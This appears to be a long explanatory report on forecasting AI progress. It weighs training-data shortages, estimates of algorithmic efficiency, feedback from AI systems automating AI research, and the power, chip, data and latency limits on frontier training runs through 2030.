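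Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on external data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Their internal spending on data is harder to establish. Some guess that generating data uses about 20% of compute. If that share applied to the $9 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025, data generation would account for $1.8 billion.

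Covering the whole economy could cost much more. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would give AI systems more than 300 years of experience per job. At 40 hours a week, that is about 690,000 hours per job. If a developer pays $100 an hour, one job costs $69 million and 1,000 jobs cost $69 billion, more than OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. If the developer instead pays people an extra $10 an hour to record work they would do anyway, the total falls to $6.9 billion.

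However, money may not be enough. Transformer notes that plain recordings of people at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Demonstrations also become less useful as models improve, because imitating experts cannot take a model far beyond them. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from people. To exceed it, AI systems would have to produce better demonstrations than any person could, for instance by spending much longer on each problem.

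### Training methods that need less text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text and making the model larger both helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text.

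Two changes helped. One was to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The other change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, perhaps because each model learns different patterns. This table shows how many times more text the standard method would need for the same result:

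| Method | Gain in data efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.1× | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 2.3× | Extrapolated |
| Average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75× | Measured |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.2× | Extrapolated |

The standard method already repeats the text as often as is useful, so these gains come on top of those from repetition. They may partly overlap with the gains from rewriting, since both help a model learn more from the same documents. A forecaster should therefore not simply multiply the two.

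The method replaces text with compute, but it uses a lot of compute for the text it saves. If each of the five models makes 16 passes over the text, they use about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP in total, about 11,000 times as much as training a compute-optimal model on 200 million tokens. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would take almost seven years to achieve such an increase, and its demand for text would meanwhile grow about 100-fold. Even if unlimited repetition is worth 16 times the original text, a further 3.75-fold gain brings the total to only 60 times.

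Kim and colleagues did not try to save compute, so it may be possible to get much of the benefit with less. In one test, a model with 300 million parameters generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on both that text and the original text. The new model did about as well as they extrapolated a single model of unlimited size would. They also compressed eight averaged models into one, which kept 83% of the improvement. The single model takes less compute to run, but the developer still has to train all eight first.

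Kim and colleagues' most impressive result is in mathematics. They continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of maths text. Eight such models averaged together scored 40.6% on three maths tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But the comparison favours their method, because the model trained on more text used the original settings. Changing the batch size alone had already raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

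It is also unclear whether the gains hold for frontier models. Kim and colleagues found similar improvements with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text, and their fitted curves predict that they will persist. But DeepSeek pre-trained its 2026 model on about 20,000 times as much text.

### Would data shortages stop AI-driven research?

In his essay, Davidson expects a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research themselves and improve AI methods ever faster without needing more chips. It would begin roughly when a company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Davidson thinks data shortages would slow this process but not stop it from accelerating. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the shortages would stretch it out over several more years. Reed was responding to an earlier version of the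 argument, since Transformer published his objections before Davidson's essay appeared.

Davidson assumes that better training methods don't require more data. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extend the past trend in algorithmic efficiency, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite supporting work, which finds that most past progress in algorithms made better use of data, but they also cite researchers who think a lack of good data could hold AI back. Davidson concedes that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, the efficiency trend could weaken as data become harder to improve.

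Data quality leads to the most important step in his argument. Above the human-quality ceiling, AI systems can no longer draw on what experts know, so each improvement takes longer. Davidson assumes that the delay is about the same at every step. Suppose that three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months:

| Effect of the data shortage | First improvement | Second | Third |
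|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8.4 months | 5.9 months |
| Each improvement takes 50% longer | 18 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| The delay factor starts at 1.5 and grows by half each time | 18 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Progress still accelerates if the delay is constant, as Davidson says, but it slows down if the delay grows. The delay might grow if AI systems' work became harder to check as it became more advanced. Davidson points out that data quality is already close to the human ceiling in many areas and that progress there may not have slowed, which would suggest the effect is small.

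He also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand current AI methods partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI system invents a new method, no such material exists. A few papers would not be enough, because models need many more examples than people do. AI systems would have to write a large and varied set of examples themselves, which takes compute and may not work as well as human text. Davidson expects this to slow progress until training methods need fewer examples. Reed is more pessimistic because he thinks automated researchers will be bad at finding entirely new methods.

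The next premise is that learning methods transfer between domains even when trained models do not. AlphaZero's learning method can master both chess and Go, although a model trained only on chess cannot play Go. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was made for text but also works for images and sound. Davidson concludes that AI systems could practise on digital tasks to develop a method that learns from few examples, then apply that method to physical work. If this is right, the poor transfer between RL environments is weak evidence about the later stages of an intelligence explosion, because those experiments tested trained models rather than learning methods.

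Sceptics doubt that a method developed on digital tasks would work as well in the physical world. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects developers to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Others point to self-driving cars. Safety limits how quickly a car can learn on real roads, so they have taken decades to develop, even with simulation. Davidson's examples, AlphaZero and the Transformer, are methods that turned out to transfer well, and a fair test would also include methods that didn't.

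Reed's main objection is that models can't learn many research skills from existing data, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. These skills are tacit, meaning that people learn them through practice and cannot fully explain them. His examples are research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Davidson replies that AI companies have full access to the work they want to automate, so they can see where their systems fail and create data to fix it. But he partly agrees with Reed, accepting that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

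Reed also thinks each new kind of data takes a long time to use well. His example is the chip manufacturer TSMC. Even if all its employees wore cameras and explained what they were doing, he thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin with, their first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. This is a good argument about automating chip production, but it is weaker against an explosion limited to software, where companies can run many experiments in a day and already have records of much of the work.

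For the wider economy, access to data may matter more than the time needed to record it. Many companies buy AI services only if the supplier promises not to train on their data. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay these customers enough to allow it, or train a separate model for each one. He thinks competition would then push reluctant companies to follow. He guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion itself.

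Several observations could show who is closer to the truth:

| What to observe | Would favour Davidson | Would favour Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples a model needs to learn a new job | Fall sharply with each generation of models | Stay about the same |
| Learning methods developed on maths and code | Work on accounting software or robots with little change | Need a redesign for each field |
| Time from collecting a new kind of data to a clear improvement | Weeks | Many months, with failed attempts |
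| Expert hours needed to build a good RL environment | Fall as AI systems do more of the work | Stay high, even for experienced suppliers |
| Skill with techniques invented after the model's training | Close to its skill with older ones | Poor without many worked examples |

AI companies have most of this information, but outsiders can also test how well models handle new techniques. A tester could give a model the original papers on AI techniques published after its training data ends, and ask it to use those techniques in new experiments. The tester would then compare its performance with how well it uses older techniques of similar difficulty. If the gap shrank from one generation of models to the next, the paradigm tax would be falling.

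## Judging whether training methods will keep improving

Better training methods can save compute as well as text. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency grows by a factor g every year:

**compute needed after t years = compute needed now / g^t**

If training efficiency triples each year, a result that took 9 units of compute needs 3 units a year later and 1 unit after two years. A developer that still uses 9 units after two years can train a model that would have taken 81 units with the old methods. Forecasters multiply actual compute by efficiency and call the product effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and better methods account for 44% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

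OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### Estimating efficiency from past models

The most direct method is to pick a test score and compare how much compute successive models needed to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

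*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that such estimates can vary about tenfold depending on the score the methods must reach. An old method can often reach an easy score with only a little more compute than a new one, so progress looks small, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard score, which makes progress look huge.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 230 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), instead of relying on a single performance threshold. They estimated how much of the improvement over time came from larger models and more data, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year, and roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

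This kind of estimate measures the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Suppose models improve in one year as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would have improved them, but compute grew only fourfold. The remaining factor of three counts as efficiency, whatever caused it. It's also hard to separate the effect of newer methods from that of more compute, because the models with the newest methods usually had the most compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument that correcting for this could make the total gain about ten times smaller.

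Both language-model studies measure how well a model predicts text, which leaves out most of what post-training adds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a measure from test scores instead. They assume that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty:

**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

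If capability is measured on a single scale, researchers can estimate how much less compute later models need to reach the same level. Chan and colleagues report one such estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or rises 6.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a figure of about 60-fold.

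| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Cost in two years of a result that costs 9 units now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× | 2.0 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | Whole training process | 3.5× | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability | 6.3× | 0.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Whole training process | 10× | 0.09 |
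| MIRI, 2025 | Highest estimate | 60× | 0.0025 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. A study of pre-training, for example, misses the estimated tenfold gain from reasoning models. The estimates also cover different periods, and recent figures are less certain because developers have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

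Matching an old result is also easier than producing a new one. A developer catching up can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. If the cost of matching a result fell 60-fold a year, the developer could match a $400 million training run a year later for less than $7 million. That rate would matter a lot for how fast capabilities spread, but it is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

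The ECI allows a rough check, because Cunningham and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points on the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out at most 19 months earlier, so effective compute grew about 12-fold between them. If efficiency had grown 60-fold a year and compute fourfold a year, effective compute would have grown several thousand-fold. The relationship between compute and points is uncertain, but probably not uncertain enough to explain that gap.

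### How much of the gain is better data

The improvement that compute doesn't explain can come from better algorithms or better training data, and measuring it as a single residual doesn't separate the two. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge therefore objects to calling the whole residual "algorithmic progress".

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better models from that of better data. They compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, an open model with newer optimisers, activation functions and other components. They also compared OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with newer datasets released up to 2025. One of these was UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered a scrape of the whole web by training a classifier to predict which text would improve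 a model. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a smaller gain from data. They cite a large comparison in which the best new dataset made training ten times more efficient, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain is 11% of a 22,000-fold gain, and a tenfold gain is 23%.

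The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Patel and Han start in 2019, after the Transformer had replaced older designs. Without that change, Gundlach and colleagues' figures for the other improvements to models multiply to about tenfold by 2023. A data gain of three- to tenfold would then be a third to a half of the total on a log scale. So data probably explains a large part of progress since 2019 but only a small part since 2012.

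The recent period matters more for a forecast. A developer can remove the worst text from its training set only once, and Cunningham and colleagues think filtering was probably a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for post-training, which developers can produce with help from AI systems. Filtering may also matter less at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

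### Gains that grow with compute

Some methods improve efficiency by a much larger factor on large training runs than on small ones, so a threefold gain measured at one scale may not hold at another. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

Most innovations made little difference. Individual changes to the Transformer, such as better optimisers or normalisation, each saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement over an LSTM, the type of network developers used before, was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains, including the one from the Transformer itself.

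The researchers then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The Transformer's advantage kept growing:

| Comparison | LSTM compute needed per unit of Transformer compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Easier loss target | 7.9 | Small training runs |
| Harder loss target | 29 | Small training runs |
| Compute of leading models in 2017 | 77 | Extrapolated |
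| Compute of leading models in 2023 | 352 | Extrapolated |

The last figure assumes that developers still divided compute between parameters and data as Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020. Switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplies it by 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. All other improvements multiply it by a further 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this total in logarithmic terms. That leaves a factor of 6.5 to reach 22,000, which better data, tokenisers or many small innovations might explain.

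Efficiency can therefore appear to grow even when nobody invents anything. If developers kept using today's mixture-of-experts Transformer and only increased their compute by the usual factor of about four a year, efficiency measured against an LSTM would rise 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Efficiency would not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, over which Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold advantage.

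These figures imply that the advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute only doubled each year, the apparent gain would drop from 63% to 27%, and with constant compute it would be zero. A shortage of money for chips would therefore also slow measured progress in methods, so forecasters should not treat funding and that progress as independent.

Forecasters also risk counting the same gain twice if they multiply compute by an efficiency trend that started with LSTMs and then put the result into a Transformer scaling law. Both the trend and the law include the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs.

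To avoid this, the forecaster can measure from an early Transformer instead. The Chinchilla rule and the smaller improvements together gave about a tenfold gain between 2017 and 2023, or 1.5-fold a year. Adding a three- to tenfold gain from better data raises the rate to 1.8- to 2.1-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, also puts the gain from core learning algorithms since 2018 at about tenfold, but it draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. These rates leave out post-training, which has probably improved faster.

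The evidence has serious gaps. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from runs of around 10^16 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930 instead of 3,360. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might reduce the difference between the two. On the other hand, the paper may understate how much scale matters, because it counts mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains that kept growing with compute.

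It is unclear whether post-training gains depend on scale in the same way. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that occur. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of containing a solution. If a larger model solves it once in ten attempts, the chance is 99.9%. This suggests reinforcement learning works better on stronger models, but nobody has published measurements as clean as those for pre-training.

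Forethought points out that scale dependence can support either a lower or a higher forecast. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline figures suggest. Using numbers from the earlier version of the paper, the essay estimates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, and almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. But larger training runs may also make new methods worthwhile that nobody could have noticed before, and past progress is little guide to how many of these there are.

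### How large experiments need to be

Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much they have needed so far. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

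The amounts of computation were often tiny. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. At 25% utilisation, a single H100 could repeat them in less than two days. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of these nine still need a lot of hardware for a short time, for example to test how to spread a model over many chips.

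Barnett found that half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But the compute needed per innovation has risen about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2 million at the rental price used earlier for a run of 10^26. OpenAI's projected research compute budget for 2025 would pay for 4,000 experiments of that size. Frontier training compute has grown faster, by four- to fivefold a year, so innovations have needed a shrinking fraction of the compute used in a frontier run.

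Barnett counted only published experiments, so he left out failed attempts, which may use most of the compute, and many later tests at larger scale. Closed models may rely on discoveries that took more compute to find. He also weighted every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two of them.

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule required experiments of very different sizes. Small experiments were enough to show that the Transformer worked, but not how large its advantage would become. The Chinchilla rule corrected an error that came partly from experimenting with models that were too small, and the model that confirmed it took almost 15,000 times as much compute as the original Transformer experiments. If future gains resemble the Chinchilla rule, developers without large amounts of compute may not recognise the best ideas.

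### Whether more researchers can make up for less compute

A laboratory with too little compute for experiments could hire more people to choose and design them carefully. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well this works by looking at how much research compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee as the price of compute fell relative to wages between 2014 and 2024.

In their first model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a company to use about 28% more compute per employee. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending, as one would expect if labor and compute are substitutes.

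The second model counts experiments close to the size of frontier models, instead of raw compute. If frontier training runs become four times as large, the same research compute is enough for only a quarter as many of these experiments. The price of such an experiment therefore rose faster than wages, even though the price of each operation fell. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they could not easily use staff instead. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff are useless without extra experiments.

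Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This is a particular problem for the second model, where it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed, which it could easily have done over ten years.

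The first model has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

The first model assumes that experiments need no more compute as frontier models grow, and the second that they need proportionally more. Barnett's data falls between the two, since experiments grew a lot but more slowly than frontier runs. This evidence is only suggestive, because published experiments may differ from those inside companies. The most important factor is how well researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. If they can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute.

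### Abilities that present methods may not reach

Efficiency could keep improving on tasks that models already practise without helping with others. Sceptics point especially to sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs to become competent at something. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 1.1 billion tokens in 20 years, while DeepSeek's 2026 model trained on 30,000 times as many tokens.

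In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved the training data. A model that is good at spreadsheets and web browsing may simply have had a lot of training on both, and its successor may need as much for the next skill. Benchmarks would then show rapid progress as long as developers kept adding data for the skills being tested.

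A related concern is continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. A new employee improves over months of corrections and small failures. A language model can use notes about its earlier work, but its parameters normally stay the same after training. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees a contradiction in developers paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments for particular programs, such as Excel. If models were close to learning as people do, he argues, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed", since they could learn such skills on the job.

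This is a good argument against some very short forecasts, but the spending on environments is weaker evidence than it seems. A company can train a model once to use Excel and sell the skill to millions of customers. It might prefer to do so even if every copy could learn Excel in a month.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field needs new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the period from 2026 another age of research. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in this view because his company has raised $3 billion, which is too little to compete with the largest developers on scale.

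The returns to reinforcement learning are also uncertain. It made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much another tenfold increase in compute would add. Part of the recent gain also came from giving reinforcement learning a larger share of training compute, and developers can't keep raising that share.

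Results from 2026 count against the more pessimistic forecasts. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a project, which bears directly on the research judgement that sceptics expected to be hard to train. Its 2025 models made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

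Anthropic produced the last two results itself. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete, although these take people hours or days. More importantly, none of these results shows that models learn from fewer examples. Patel could be right about why models improve and still underestimate how far developers can get by adding data.

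### When AI systems do some of the research

If AI systems speed up the search for better methods, past rates of progress may be too low. The question is whether each improvement helps researchers enough to make the next one come sooner, even with the same people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and write the condition as a product:

**return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1**

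The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. The last factor is the number of ECI points gained with each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, which is about 6.5. Progress therefore accelerates by itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 15%.

They estimate that the real figure has been at most about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is probably too high, because people tend to overrate the help they get and because staff are only one input to research.

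The conclusion depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic efficiency one believes. This table keeps their other assumptions and changes only that number:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.1× | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6.3× | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

At 3-fold a year, the 9% figure is below the threshold and the feedback is too weak. At 6.3-fold the figure is at the threshold, and at tenfold it is above. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

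Even if the condition holds at first, it may not hold for long. AI systems probably help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. If the program already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Once such gains run out, progress would depend on the parts of research that AI speeds up less.

Cunningham and colleagues give scale dependence as another reason for caution. In their extreme example, performance equals compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles performance from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency further, to 100, has no effect until the developer gets more compute.

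Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI systems do all the research. They cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, although two of the uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. With average values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. They ignore shortages of compute and data in this calculation. Forethought, in its essay on data, expects such shortages to slow the process.

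The starting speed comes from a period when compute was growing quickly. If the first doubling takes 13 months, as in Forethought's estimate for constant compute, the same calculation gives about four years. The return to research would probably also be lower, because growing compute has inflated the estimates of it, as Chan and colleagues accept. If the return fell below 1, progress would slow even with AI systems doing all the work.

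## Working out which limit takes effect first

Estimates of the money, text and power available to a developer come in dollars, tokens and gigawatts, so they don't show directly which will run short first. To compare them, a forecaster can convert each one into the largest training run it would allow in a given year. A run that needs every input can be no larger than the tightest limit permits:

**largest possible run = the smallest of the runs allowed by money, chips, power, data and latency**

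Latency here means the unavoidable delays within training, which set a minimum time for a run of a given size. Repeating the calculation for several years shows when the trend in training compute exceeds the smallest limit and growth has to slow. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error in the smallest limit shifts that date by about 1.7 years.

### Four limits in 2030

Epoch AI applied this method in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Fourfold growth a year would take them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The study estimates what one developer could obtain by then, with 80% ranges:

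| Limit | Supply for one training run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The power estimate shows how the conversion works. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts.

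The power capacity of American data centres could grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with about 30 of the 90 left for AI. The best-supplied developer might use 26% of that AI capacity for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts, which is slightly more than the 6 the run needs.

For data, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter makes the compute of the largest run 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. A 50-fold uncertainty about tokens therefore becomes a roughly 3,000-fold uncertainty about its compute, so data has by far the widest range in the table.

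Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030, and that power is the most likely constraint, followed by chips. This order depends on images and video being useful for training. Epoch AI calculated that the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support a run of only 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If nothing could supplement that text, data would be a tighter limit than power.

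Taking the smallest number is correct only for inputs that a run needs together. A developer can train on a single campus, with 1 to 5 gigawatts, or connect data centres in different regions, which gives it more power but requires fast links between them. For connected data centres, Epoch AI took the smaller of the run that power allows and the run that the links allow. It then took the larger of that result and the run possible on a single campus, because the developer can choose either option.

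The study does not consider whether anyone would pay for such a run. It estimates that the chips would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. A forecaster can use this estimate to add money as a fifth limit. At the same prices, a developer with $50 billion to spend on chips could train with only 5 × 10^28 FLOP, so it would reach the money limit before the power limit.

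### Why more chips cannot always speed up training

A model learns in steps, and each step must finish before the next can begin. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters. Most models also have layers that must run one after another. Spreading the work over more chips makes each chip's share smaller, but starting a calculation and passing the result to other chips still takes a few millionths of a second.

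These delays are negligible today, but they add up in very large runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the largest run that could finish in three months:

- Each matrix multiplication, the basic operation in training, takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. Their simplified model has 100 layers and does four multiplications per layer, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
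- Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can learn from 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 440 trillion parameters and a run of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

A larger run could not finish in time, however many chips the developer bought. The limit rises with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch would allow a run four times as large. But larger batches help only up to a point. The model uses each batch to estimate how it should change its parameters, much as a pollster uses a sample to estimate public opinion. Once the estimate is precise enough, further examples add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

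**progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)**

At the critical batch size, a step achieves half the greatest possible progress. A batch ten times as large achieves 91%, so the developer processes ten times as much text for only 1.8 times the progress.

Better models can use larger batches, because their remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. It is unclear how fast the critical batch size grows. Theory suggests that it grows as training compute to the power 1/6, while researchers at DeepSeek found an exponent of about 0.33. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the critical batch size would grow about 5-fold with the first exponent and 21-fold with the second.

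Training becomes inefficient well before it reaches the latency limit, because chips increasingly have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. For a three-month run on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, each chip does less than 80% of the useful work it could do alone. This estimate is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For a mixture of experts, the threshold is 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

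If batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek's result implies, training stays efficient up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The researchers consider this rather optimistic because many of DeepSeek's models were trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal. They also warn that their simpler formulas could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

Faster hardware would help too, especially if several parts improve together. In their simulations for dense models, connecting all chips as fast as those within a single server raises the efficient limit 20-fold, and cutting all delays tenfold raises it fivefold. Doing both raises it 2,500-fold, to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, so a forecaster who tested each improvement separately would miss most of the gain.

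The delay caused by distance between data centres would still allow very large training runs. Epoch AI considered a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 kilometres linking the main American data-centre regions. Exchanging results around it would take 110 milliseconds per step, which allows about 240 million steps in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, the speculated size for GPT-4, a run could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP if this delay were the only limit.

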